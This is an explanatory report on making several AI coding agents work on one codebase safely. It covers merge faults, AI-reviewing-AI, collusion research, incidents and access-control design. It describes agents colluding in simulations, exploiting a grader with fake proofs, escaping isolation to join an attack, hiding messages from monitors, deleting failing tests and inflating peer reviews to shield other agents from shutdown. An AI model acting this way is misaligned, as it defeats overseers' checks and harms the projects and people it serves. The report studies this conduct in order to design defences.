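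Merge queues can also have faults. GitHub (2026) reported in *An update on GitHub availability* that, on April 23, a fault in its queue undid changes that projects had already merged. It affected 2,092 pull requests in 658 repositories, all using a merge method that squashes each pull request into one commit. Git still had the lost changes in its history, but the main branches were wrong, and GitHub could not safely repair all of them automatically. The tool meant to combine these projects' work safely had caused a lost update. A project could look for such faults by checking after each merge that earlier changes are still present.

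### Reading the combined difference

A person or an agent could also review all the changes made since the last version that somebody read in full. In the addresses example, this reviewer would see both the new page and the new role for contractors, and might connect them.

In *AI agent collisions*, a developer's advice on running several agents, Hall (2026) recommends looking for duplicate implementations, changed assumptions about defaults, and database changes that depend on the order in which they are applied. When two changes clash, Hall suggests checking what each agent was trying to achieve before choosing a fix. Agents asked only to reconcile each other's edits often produce a third version that nobody wanted.

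The main drawback of reviewing combined changes is the time it takes the reviewer. Twenty changes of 100 lines make a combined difference of 2,000 lines. Reviewing everything merged so far after each merge would mean reading 21,000 lines in total, but waiting until the end gives faults longer to spread into other work. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research as showing that attention limits how well people review, and that a change's size and spread affect how many defects they find. A reviewer may therefore find fewer defects in one difference of 2,000 lines than in twenty of 100.

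Reading selected combinations would probably be better. An analysis like SubmitQueue's could identify changes that affect the same part of the program, and a reviewer could read those together with the original requests. Whoever assigns the tasks may also know which ones are related.

Reviewers of agents' work rarely get pointers to related changes. *Humans Integrate, Agents Fix* (2026) found that references between agent-written pull requests occurred in only 4.2% of cases, and that people created nearly all of them. Pull requests with references were associated with more review effort. This may be because reading related changes together takes longer, or because people add references mostly to difficult changes.

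### Who reviews agents' pull requests

Reviewing combined changes would add work for people who already leave many agent pull requests unreviewed. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests had no review. People took part in reviewing only 16%, and other AI systems handled the rest of the reviews alone.

In repositories with pull requests from both agents and humans, people took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the humans'. But about a quarter of their comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, such as to fix something, compared with under 2% on human work. Duma and colleagues also count comments as brief as "thanks" as human review, so these review rates may overstate how much code people examined.

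More recent data suggest that people have become more careful. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same as for human pull requests. However, the developer who started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent pull requests, compared with a corresponding figure of 21.5% for human pull requests. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author. A second reader matters for combined changes because the developer may know nothing about the other agents at work.

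Agents' code also seems to need more discussion. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Some projects have responded with rules. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), they generally allow AI assistance but require contributors to disclose it, involve a person and take responsibility for the result.

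Automatic review may not reduce maintainers' work. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied projects that adopted the AI reviewer GitHub introduced in February 2025. Human pull requests went through review faster, but the projects received more pull requests overall, and their maintainers had more to review. Pull requests from automated accounts took longer to merge. Most of these accounts were programs that follow fixed rules, and AI agents wrote only 1.7% of all the pull requests, so the slowdown may not apply to agents' work. The increase in volume is still a concern, because developers who can get instant feedback may submit more work for a person to approve.

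### Whether AI reviewers repeat AI authors' mistakes

An AI reviewer is most useful if it notices what the author overlooked. Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of defects in general but 60% of the defects that a particular author tends to produce. The 20% figure then understates how many of that author's mistakes will get through. Such a gap is a serious possibility when the author and reviewer are the same model. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik found that the same agent product wrote both changes in nearly all overlapping pairs, so one model could easily write two incompatible changes and then review them both.

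*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. On one set of tests, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If a question has four options, picking wrong answers at random would give 33%. Using a reviewer model from another developer should therefore help somewhat, but perhaps less as models improve.

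Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this with 150 errors planted in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two fresh reviews by the same model together found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a model from another company together found 56.7%, a significant improvement (*p* = 0.006). Of all the errors found by a pair of reviews, 52% were found by both reviews when the same model did the reviewing, compared with 37–46% when different models did.

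The experiment doesn't show that the improvement came from having a different model. Two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have been better at finding these errors. The records for Claude's reviews lack the model's original output, and Song excluded one run whose origin was uncertain. The mixed pair still missed over 40% of the errors.

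In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models review solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return either the original or a corrected version.

| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude's review of its own work fixed three solutions and broke three. GPT-5.5's review of Claude's work also fixed three but broke thirteen. Claude's review of GPT-5.5's work helped a lot, but Claude working alone did slightly better at about half the cost. On these problems, the reviewer's ability seems to have mattered more than whether it was a different model from the one that wrote the solution. A reviewer that only comments, or that has to run the tests before changing anything, might break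 fewer solutions.

Neither experiment asked reviewers to find changes that work separately but fail together. For these, what the reviewer can see may matter more than which model does the review. An excellent model from another company can't find the problem if it sees only `bulk_update` and the version of the code without the cache. A weaker model that sees both changes might find it, provided it isn't deliberately coordinating with the author.

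## Collusion between agents that can communicate

A reviewing agent can't protect a project if it has agreed with the authoring agent to approve bad changes. The messages and shared files that help agents coordinate their work also let them make such agreements.

### What counts as collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides the failures of groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination is when agents with the same goal fail to work together. Conflict is when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Collusion is when agents cooperate in a way that the people responsible for the system don't want. The table adds two situations that people could mistake for collusion.

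| Situation | Example with two coding agents |
|---|---|
| Useful cooperation | They agree on a function's arguments before either of them writes it. |
| Miscoordination | Each expects the other to write a shared function, so neither does. |
| Conflict | They work for different developers, and each keeps undoing the other's change to make its own feature work. |
| Collusion | They agree to approve each other's changes without running the tests. |
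| Similar behaviour without communication | Each deletes the same failing test on its own branch, unaware that the other has done so. |

Collusion usually involves a secret agreement, such as one between firms to keep prices high at their customers' expense, but it doesn't always require messages. Hammond and colleagues describe how German petrol stations adopted software that set prices automatically. Profit margins then rose by 28% in areas with two competitors, which suggests the programs had learned not to undercut each other. Economists call this tacit collusion. Two coding agents that regularly reviewed each other's work could perhaps become lenient in the same way, if each adapted to the reviews it received.

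Copies of one model can also behave alike because they have the same training. If a model deletes a particular failing test in 80% of its runs, two copies choosing independently will both delete it about 64% of the time. Blocking messages would not change this or stop a reviewer from repeating the mistakes of an author that runs on the same model. An experimenter can test whether communication matters by running the same tasks with and without a communication channel.

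Private or extensive communication does not prove collusion either. For example, Anthropic gave 45 agents their own virtual machines and a shared forum, and asked them to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects and review each other's findings. These agents were supposed to coordinate. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists distinguishing harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation, which it calls the "boundary problem", among the open challenges in preventing collusion.

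### How Colosseum measures collusion

To tell them apart, an auditor needs to know what the agents were supposed to achieve and how well they normally do. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, first published in February 2026 and since revised, built a set of simulations around this comparison. In one of them, each agent acts for a software engineer and helps to share out tickets, which are requests for work such as fixing a bug:

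1. Each agent learns how the team scores points, along with private information about its own skills and available time.
2. The agents discuss their plans for several rounds on a public channel. In some runs, two of them also have a private channel.
3. Each agent chooses one ticket or none.
4. A program calculates the team's score. The team gains points for every ticket chosen, especially urgent ones. It loses points when a ticket demands a lot of effort from the agent that took it, or when two agents choose the same one.

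Nakamura and colleagues call a group of agents that coordinates its choices a coalition, and measure collusion by how much it costs the team:

Δ = *F*(normal operation) − *F*(with the coalition),

where *F* is the team's score. Suppose a team normally scores 10. Two agents then agree to take the easiest tickets and leave the urgent ones to agents without the right skills, and the team scores 7. The loss is 10 − 7 = 3. An auditor has to decide how large a loss to count as collusion, so this case would pass a threshold of 2 but not a threshold of 4.

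The loss does not show why the score fell. Two honest agents could also lose the team 3 points by mistakenly choosing the same ticket. And a coalition can benefit without lowering the team's score. If its two members gain a point each and two other agents lose a point each, the team still scores 10. A similar thing happened in a hospital simulation where the researchers told coalitions to favour themselves. Coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies usually did better than the other agents, while the hospital's overall results stayed about as good as in honest runs.

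The researchers therefore also measure a coalition's advantage. For each agent, they calculate how many more points it could have scored by choosing differently while the other agents' choices stayed the same. If each agent outside the coalition could have scored 3 more points, and each agent inside only 1 more, the coalition's advantage is the difference, 2 points.

They examine the messages separately. A language model, GPT-5.4, reads the conversations and rates the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5. Combining both measures gives four possible results:

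| | The coalition gained an advantage | The coalition gained no advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Suspicious messages** | Direct collusion | Attempted collusion |
| **Innocent messages** | Hidden collusion | No evidence of collusion |

An auditor needs to see both the agents' messages and their actions to judge collusion. From the messages alone, the auditor would miss hidden collusion and might punish agents for plans they never carried out. Without the messages, the auditor would miss failed attempts to collude and might mistake a lucky choice of tickets for a conspiracy.

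### Results across nineteen models

In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel and compared the results with runs that had only the public one. They did not hint that the pair should collude, and they call any collusion that followed "unprompted". In further runs, they told the pair to maximise its joint reward.

| | Private channel only | Private channel and instructions to favour the pair |
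|---|---|---|
| Models whose pairs gained an advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose message rating rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The claim in the paper's abstract that most models have a propensity to collude when they get a private channel is too strong. Some advantage appeared in 11 of 19 models, but about half would show one by chance even if the channel had no effect. A test in the paper's appendix found no reliable effect on actions. On average, the channel raised the pair's advantage by 0.31 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19. It did change what agents wrote, raising the message rating by 0.51 points (0.35 to 0.71).

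Even the change in messages may be mostly harmless. In the paper's example of an unprompted message, an agent claims a task that suits its skills and suggests that its partner take a different one, which is a sensible way to avoid duplicating work. The experiment also can't separate the effect of secrecy from that of having more opportunity to talk.

There is some evidence that individual models act on a private channel. When the researchers ran GPT-4.1 mini 50 times instead of 10, its pairs gained an average advantage of 2.18 points (0.07 to 4.30). But they chose this model because it had shown a large effect in the first runs, so the result is more likely to be exaggerated. Larger models generally showed less unprompted collusion in their actions than smaller ones. Claude Opus 4.6 gained little advantage in any of the simulations, even when instructed to favour the pair.

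Some agents planned to collude but didn't carry out their plans, which the paper calls "collusion on paper". Pairs running Kimi K2 discussed how to benefit themselves but often chose ordinary tickets. To check whether other agents had simply taken the best tickets, the researchers let the colluding pair choose first. The pair still gained very little, although better choices were available. With this model, a plain instruction to maximise the pair's reward worked better than detailed instructions to deceive the others.

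Across the nineteen models, how suspicious the messages became was not significantly related to how much the pair gained. Monitoring only the messages would therefore have been a poor way to tell which models' agents were benefiting.

### Who can talk to whom

Nakamura and colleagues also varied the public network. Teams in which every agent could talk to every other agent made better choices and were less susceptible to unprompted collusion than teams with fewer connections.

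More connections let agents check what they hear, but they don't help much if many of the agents they ask are lying. In a simulation about scheduling meetings, dishonest agents falsely claimed that a colleague was away all week. When each lied about a different colleague, few agents believed the claims in networks where everyone was at most two steps apart, because they could ask someone close to the source. When several repeated the same lie about one colleague, on most networks belief in it rose roughly in line with the number of liars.

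The researchers also tried three ways for a coalition to persuade others: presenting bad choices as helpful, claiming authority and offering favours. They report that presenting bad choices as helpful was the most consistently effective, but their detailed results are less clear. That tactic and claiming authority each helped the coalition in only five of nine combinations of model and network, and offering favours helped in three. Each combination had only five different starting set-ups, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

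### Reducing collusion

One remedy was to have a model monitor the agents' private messages. The researchers tested this in 40 paired runs, with two GPT-5.4 mini agents told to collude and another copy of the model as the monitor. When the monitor found the agents coordinating as a subgroup, it posted a report on the public channel. Monitoring reduced the coalition's average advantage from 3.8 points to 0.4 (*p* = 0.014).

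The monitor may have worked well partly because its task was easy. It had to flag any private agreement about who would take which ticket, regardless of the effect on other agents. It would therefore also flag two honest agents that privately split tickets to avoid duplicate work. The researchers tested it only on pairs instructed to collude, so they did not measure its false-positive rate.

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) sets a fairer test for monitors that read agents' messages along with the model's internal activity as it writes them. The honest groups in the test include agents that coordinate in a private channel for legitimate reasons and agents that refuse instructions to collude. The paper mainly reports how much collusion a monitor catches at a rate of one false alarm per hundred honest groups. Even that rate could be too high if collusion is rare. If 10 groups in 10,000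 collude, a monitor that catches all 10 will also raise about 100 false alarms.

Nakamura and colleagues' other remedy was to give agents a reliable record to check claims against. Once every agent could see when their colleague was really available, the number that believed the false claim fell from 8 of 40 to none. Coding agents that can read each other's code can check claims against it, which would have exposed the false reports in CooperBench.

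### How far tickets resemble code

Software development involves deciding who does what. Carlini's agents claimed tasks from a shared folder, much as Colosseum's agents claim tickets. A coalition that takes the easy work and leaves the rest would be a problem for any project. It would also be hard to recognise, because agents may avoid difficult tasks without colluding. Cursor's agents avoided such tasks with no sign of an agreement.

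Agents in the ticket simulation don't write code. Each makes one choice, no ticket depends on another, and there are no tests, reviews or merges. So an agent can't weaken a test, approve a partner's faulty change, or split a harmful change into two parts that look innocent separately. The simulation also leaves out harm that appears later, such as a fault that users discover weeks after two agents let it through.

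The loss would also be harder to measure in code. Colosseum has an exact formula for the team's score, but a software project has only proxies, such as the share of tests passed. These can vary a lot between honest runs, as they did in Geng and Neubig's two runs on minitorch. A fall from 10 to 7 in a single run would therefore be very weak evidence of collusion, and an auditor would need to compare many runs with and without the suspected coalition.

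Colosseum's auditor is also told which agents might be colluding. In a real project, an auditor would first have to find them among all possible pairs and larger groups. The results are therefore better evidence about how agents divide up work than about whether they would sabotage a codebase together or whether anyone would notice.

### A channel nobody planned

Nakamura and colleagues created the private channels in their experiments, but agents can also find channels themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with agents it meant to isolate from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of these agents communicated through a shared service, and some 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Separate sandboxes do not isolate agents that can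 all write to the same service.

### Open records as a safeguard

Removing every shared record would make collusion harder, but agents and people would also lose a way to discover it. An experiment at Google DeepMind illustrates both effects. Researchers gave 100 agents 71 mathematical problems (Clark, 2026, in the AI newsletter *Import AI 472*; The Next Web, *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*). The agents had a public message board, private messages and a shared library. When the automatic grader accepted a proof, the system added it to the library for everyone to read.

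After the agents had solved 37 problems honestly, one of them found a flaw in the grader. Others learned the trick from the library and from messages, and within 27 minutes agents had submitted accepted but fake proofs for the remaining 34 problems. The agents then fell into four groups:

| Group | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Cheated without hesitation | 9% |
| Refused at first, then cheated | 5% |
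| Refused and objected | 24% |
| Never noticed | 62% |

The agents were competing for credit and seem mostly to have copied the trick rather than agreed on a plan, so this was not collusion in the usual sense. But an agreed plan could spread through a library in the same way.

Of the 38% who noticed, nearly two thirds objected. Some examined the fake proofs and warned other agents, and some reported the flaw to the organisers. The Next Web argues that cutting off communication would have removed this checking without preventing the cheating. It is right about the checking but only partly right about the cheating, because although the first agent needed no help, others learned from what it had shared.

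The objections also failed to stop anything, because nobody was reading the agents' complaints during the run and the agents could not dispute a proof or remove it from the library. The researchers recommend open channels that both people and agents can audit, along with ways to resolve disputes. The 62% who never noticed are a further warning that a public record is useful only if somebody reads it in time.

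*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) tested the influence of a shared channel more directly, using coding tasks. The researchers put three agents at a time in a team chat and gave each a different task that it could not complete honestly, because one of the task's five tests contradicted the instructions. In one task, for example, the code had to identify leap years correctly, but a test expected 1900 to be a leap year. A fourth team member, which the researchers controlled, then either posted a message or said nothing.

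| What the fourth team member did | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Said it had cheated and that everyone does | 66.2% |
| Said nothing | 62.9% |
| Said it had left the test failing and reported the problem | 55.7% |

The honest message had a larger effect than the dishonest one, so a shared channel can discourage cheating as well as encourage it. Both effects were modest and appeared only in models whose cheating rate was not already close to zero or 100%. When Ozer and colleagues told teams that a human auditor would read the chat, agents discussed their tasks, which their instructions forbade, twice as often.

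A team can identify a misaligned agent and still fail to recover from the harm it causes. Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, secretly placed misaligned agents in teams playing a cooperative cooking game. Over 720 rounds, the teams eventually named nearly all of them, but they recovered only when the same message included both who was responsible and what was going wrong. Telling agents to look for the source of a problem helped in the hardest case, but it made teams with no misaligned member perform 37.5% worse. Warning coding agents that a colleague may be dishonest could similarly hurt their performance if they spend their time investigating each other's ordinary mistakes.

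Agents can also abuse a reporting system. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) tested two colluding agents that praised each other and falsely accused the rest. Agents running on most models compared the public reports, gave less weight to the accusations and ended up better off than the colluders. Fortune (2026) described research in which models gave other agents inflated performance reviews when a bad review might get those agents shut down.

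The Hugging Face incident is less encouraging than the DeepMind experiment. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* found no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1% chance of reporting the attack, at least one would almost certainly have reported it. But copies of the same model are not independent, so many copies may provide little more protection than one.

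*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes rewarding some agents for finding collusion. Agents that do the work would receive a reward for a report only after a person or a program verified it, which should discourage false accusations. Other agents would only watch messages and shared records, and their reward would depend entirely on detecting hidden coordination. Rewards for verified reports could suit software projects, because a program can verify many reports by rerunning the tests. It would be harder to verify that two agents had deliberately reviewed each other's work leniently.

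Open records are also less useful if agents can hide messages in ordinary text. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 passed a secret message to another model undetected 26% of the time, even though an equally capable model was reading the conversation. More capable models were better at hiding messages in that experiment, and GPT-4 is now an old model. But colluding agents can't damage a codebase through messages alone, so an overseer who can't decode their messages can still check whether the reviewer ran the tests it claimed to have run.

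## Deciding who can see and change what

An overseer can check whether a reviewing agent really ran the tests only if somebody has kept a record that the agent couldn't change. Choosing between isolation and sharing doesn't settle who keeps that record or who may read it, so it is clearer to treat each kind of access as a separate permission. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a standard 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines a permission as "a particular form of allowed access", such as reading as opposed to writing. Agents that change the same codebase need decisions about at least five permissions.

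| Permission | Who usually needs it | What can go wrong if many agents have it |
|---|---|---|
| Read unfinished code | An agent that is about to build on that code | It relies on something the author is about to change |
| Read plans and messages | Agents whose tasks depend on each other | They spend effort on irrelevant messages, or make private agreements |
| Write to common state, such as shared files or a test database | As few agents as possible | They overwrite each other's work or break each other's tests |
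| Merge into the main version | The integrator | An agent admits its own faulty change |
| Read the full record | The people responsible for the project | Agents find passwords in it, or use it to pass messages |

Different agents can hold these permissions. In CAID, the manager could merge, but the engineers could neither merge nor read each other's unfinished code.

Read and write access still need to be planned together, because agent A can pass information to agent B through anything that A can write and B can read. If eight agents all read and write one folder, they have 8 × 7 = 56 one-way channels between them. If each agent writes only to its own copy and an integrator decides what to publish, everything that passes between agents goes through the integrator, which can inspect it. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines complete isolation as a separation in which "no flow of information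 or control is possible". Agents that build on the same main branch are never completely isolated in this sense, because merged code carries names, comments and design decisions from one agent to the next.

Changes to the permissions themselves also need to be controlled. *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, the opening part of the 1975 paper, discusses whether a user called O'Hara could ever get access to a certain file. O'Hara may have no access now but be able to gain it by changing the access list, or by changing who can change that list. Some repositories keep their approval rules in an ordinary file. An agent that can edit that file and merge the change can give itself the other permissions, so a person should approve every change to it.

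### Four arrangements compared

In the table below, an interface means the names, arguments, results and rules through which other code uses a component.

| Arrangement | Likely conflict | When somebody finds it | Channel between agents | What an overseer can reconstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated agents with an integrator | Two agents make incompatible assumptions, or write the same thing twice | At the merge, in later tests, or after release | Merged code | Each agent's changes and each merge decision, from separate logs |
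| Isolated agents that publish only agreed interfaces | The names match but the meanings differ, or the interface turns out to be wrong | When an agent asks to change the interface, or when tests check code against it | Merged code and the interface file | The same, plus who agreed to each version and which agents used it |
| Shared reading with checked writing | An edit breaks code that another agent saved earlier | At the write if the editing agent had an out-of-date view, otherwise in tests | Every shared file, including comments | The order of accepted and rejected edits, and what each agent had read |
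| Full sharing | Agents overwrite each other or react to half-finished edits | At any time, or never if the lost work left no trace | Files, messages and anything else they share | The final files and whatever the agents logged, but often not who wrote which line |

Publishing an interface works best when one task only uses what another produces. If two agents must rewrite the same function, the hand-off results suggest letting one finish first. Shared reading with checked writing makes more sense when the code is too closely connected for anyone to write down the interfaces in advance. Full sharing is hard to justify except for short experiments, where losing an hour's edits doesn't matter much.

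A project can use different arrangements for different parts of the work. Three principles from computer security help decide which arrangement each part needs.

### Least common mechanism

*Basic Principles* lists eight rules for designing protection. One of them, least common mechanism, is that a system should have as few mechanisms as possible that several users share and everyone relies on. The 1975 paper gives two reasons. Information can pass between users through anything they share, even if nobody meant it as a channel. Also, a mechanism that serves everybody has to satisfy everybody, which is presumably harder than satisfying one or two users. Saltzer and Schroeder would therefore choose a library procedure that each user can treat as their own over a procedure in the core of the operating system, because a user who distrusts the library procedure can use something else.

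Two agents on one computer may share Git hooks, a package cache and a test database. An agent can leave text in any of these that it can write to, even though none is meant to carry messages, and a fault in one affects every agent that uses it. The service that connected supposedly isolated agents in the Hugging Face incident was a common mechanism of this kind. A designer following the principle would give each agent its own clone, cache and database, and would justify each exception.

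Some exceptions are unavoidable because agents whose code has to work together must share something. A short interface file that a person can read in a minute is safer to share than a folder of half-finished code. A merge queue is also a common mechanism, and since the project can't give every agent its own, it has to check the shared one carefully. Saltzer and Schroeder meant their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. The US government still uses the principle of least common mechanism, which *SA-8(2) Least Common Mechanism* on myctrl.tools reproduces from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue of security controls.

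### Separation of duty

Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, argued that businesses worry less about leaked secrets than about fraud and mistakes in their records. They wanted staff to change important data only through approved procedures, which they called well-formed transactions. They also called for separation of duty, which divides a job into steps that different people carry out. When a company buys something, one person authorises the order, another records the delivery, a third records the invoice, and a fourth authorises the payment. An employee would need colleagues' help to make the company pay for goods that never arrived. Their most basic rule barred anyone who could create or certify a procedure from running it on live data.

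For coding agents, the merge can be the well-formed transaction, provided no agent can change the main branch in any other way. The agent that wrote a change should not approve it or control the tests that decide whether it is merged. If an agent can edit both the payment code and the only tests that cover it, a passing test run is weak evidence that the code works. Under Clark and Wilson's basic rule, an agent that maintains the merge program also shouldn't be able to use it to merge its own work.

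Separation of duty fails if the people or agents involved collude. Clark and Wilson accepted this and suggested choosing at random who does each step, so that a dishonest employee can't rely on getting an accomplice. Suppose two of eight agents are colluding, and each change by one of them goes to a reviewer chosen at random from the other seven. The accomplice has a 1 in 7 chance of reviewing any given change. Its chance of reviewing five in a row is 1 in 16,807, but its chance of reviewing at least one of the five is 1 − (6/7)<sup>5</sup>, or about 54%. Random assignment therefore protects well against a plan that needs repeated help, but poorly against one that needs a single approval. It also works only if the reviewer is drawn after the author submits the change, because an author that knows its reviewer in advance can wait for a friendly one.

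### Records that agents can't rewrite

*Basic Principles* also considers recording break-ins instead of preventing them. A strong padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet won't keep a thief out, but the next person to open the cabinet will see the damage. Computer systems rarely relied on this approach in 1975 because a clever attacker could repair the damage and alter the record. Clark and Wilson's design included a log that procedures could add to but not edit, with enough information to reconstruct each transaction.

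An agent's own log file falls short of this if the agent can write to the folder that contains it. A program outside the agent's container should record the commands and their results. It can also link the entries so that alterations show. If *e*<sub>i</sub> is entry number *i* and *H* is a function that turns any text into a short fingerprint, the program stores

*h*<sub>i</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>i−1</sub>, *e*<sub>i</sub>)

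with each entry. Changing entry 40 then changes its fingerprint and every later one. Somebody who could rewrite the whole log could recalculate them all, so an overseer needs to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint somewhere else.

Even an unalterable log is misleading if it records the wrong actor. Git's log can do this when an agent changes the configured email address. The OpenID Foundation (2026), a standards body for online identity, warned NIST that when an agent logs in with a person's credentials, investigators can't tell from the logs whether the person or the agent acted.

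Recent proposals would give agents their own identities. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, prepared for the Australian government, recommend giving each running agent its own identifier, so that eight copies of one model remain distinguishable, and a named person who is accountable for it. *AI Identity* (2026) describes credentials that tie an agent to its owner and allow responsibility to be traced back to a person. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) stresses that an agent can be linked to its owner's identity without revealing that identity to everyone, which could matter when several companies' agents work on one open-source project.

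An agent's identity should give it only narrow permissions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends credentials that cover specified actions, expire, and can't pass from one agent to another. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) also proposes tying each identity to a signature of the agent's current code and model, and checking it at every critical operation. If somebody upgraded the model halfway through a task, the log would then show which version made which change.

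A log can correctly identify the agent that made a change without showing which agent requested it. Suppose an agent that writes help pages has no access to the payment code, so it asks the payment agent to include "one small fix". The payment agent makes the fix, and the log attributes it to the payment agent. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Drawing on *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025), Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing authority each time one agent delegates to another, and checking authority before each privileged action as well as at the start of the task. A merge program could do this by comparing the change with the request that the agent's owner originally approved.

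Much of this is still under discussion. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked the public how agents could log their "actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner" in a NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NCCoE's web page for the project, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still inviting comments late in the year. Reid and colleagues consider existing standards mature enough to link agents to accountable people, so there seems little reason to delay that part. Logging intent is harder, because even a tamper-proof record of an agent's stated reason can't prove that the reason was true.

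### Eight agents and a payment service

Suppose an online shop has eight agents working on its payment service. Agent 1 has to make it accept foreign currencies, agent 2 has to add refunds, and agent 3 has to add monthly subscriptions. All three tasks depend on the function that charges a customer. Before any of them starts, a planner writes its new interface and a person approves it:

```python
def charge(customer, amount, currency, request_id):
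    """Take a payment and return a record of it.

    amount: a whole number in the currency's smallest unit.
    request_id: repeating one returns the first payment
                without charging the customer again.
    """
```

The agents need the rules in the comment as much as the argument names. A payment of 12.50 dollars has an amount of 1250, and so does a payment of 1,250 yen, because the yen has no smaller unit in use. An agent given only the argument names might divide every amount by 100. The planner also writes tests for these rules, and the three agents can run the tests but not edit them.

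| Agent | Task | When it works | What it starts from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Foreign currencies | Immediately | The interface and the existing charging code |
| 2 | Refunds | After agent 1 | Agent 1's finished code and original request |
| 3 | Subscriptions | Immediately | The interface and a fake `charge` that follows its rules |
| 4 to 7 | Receipt emails, the daily sales report, a search page for support staff, help pages | Immediately | The main branch |
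| 8 | Upgrade the database library | After all the other changes have merged | The combined code |

Agents 1 and 2 work in sequence because both have to edit the code that stores payments. Agent 3 only needs to call `charge`, so it can work in isolation against the published interface, and its change merges after agent 1's. The library upgrade changes few lines but could affect every database query, so it goes last because any new failure at that point probably comes from the upgrade. If the interface takes 10 minutes and each task takes 30, the agents need 100 minutes, compared with 250 if all eight worked one at a time. That excludes the time people spend reviewing the changes, which could easily be longer.

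Each agent has its own clone, container and test database, and a login for a test account that can't move real money. Only the merge program can write to the main branch. The agents can't read each other's messages or unfinished code, but they can all read the interface file.

Agent 3 may discover that the interface is wrong. Banks often treat a monthly charge differently from one that the customer makes in person, so `charge` may need another argument. Agent 3 sends the integrator a request with the proposed argument, the reason for it and its effect on existing calls. If the integrator agrees, a person approves version 2 and the system sends it to agents 1 and 2 as well. A write-time check then blocks the merge of any branch that still relies on version 1.

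The division of tasks also misses a dependency through the database. Agent 5 is working on the daily sales report, which adds up the amounts in the payments table. Its task looked independent because it never calls `charge`, but once agent 1's change is live, the report will add 1,250 yen to 1,250 cents and give a meaningless total of 2,500.

Someone therefore has to look for other code that uses the same data, as well as calls to the changed function. An agent running a different model reviews each change first. For receipt emails and help pages, that review and the tests are enough, because a mistake there is easy to reverse. A person also reads the changes by agents 1, 2 and 3 together, along with the code that reads the payments table, before any of those changes merge. Reverting a faulty refund feature would repair the program but wouldn't recover money the shop had already paid out.

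For each task, the log should contain:

- the agent's identifier, its model version and the person responsible for it;
- the original request, the starting commit and the version of the interface;
- the files the agent read, the commands it ran and the results;
- requests to change the interface, and who decided them;
- the reviewers, the tests they ran, and the commit that finally merged.

The list of files read is easy to overlook, but if the sales report fails, it shows whether agent 5 misunderstood the new currency column or never had a chance to see it. A misunderstanding would be a reason to improve the agent's instructions, and a missed column a reason to change the schedule. The log should leave out passwords and card numbers. The eight agents should be able to add to it but not read it, because otherwise it would give them another way to communicate.

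### If the agents are not trusted

So far the shop has only had to guard against mistakes. The plan changes if some agents might be working together toward another goal.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), joint advice from NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, covers agents that take significant actions nobody instructed. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but the technical advice suits the payment service too. They recommend single-use infrastructure, network access only to listed addresses through a monitored gateway, and communication between agents only through intended channels. They also tell designers to expect agents to often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. The shop would therefore run each agent in a new virtual machine, with no shared package cache, and delete the machine afterwards.

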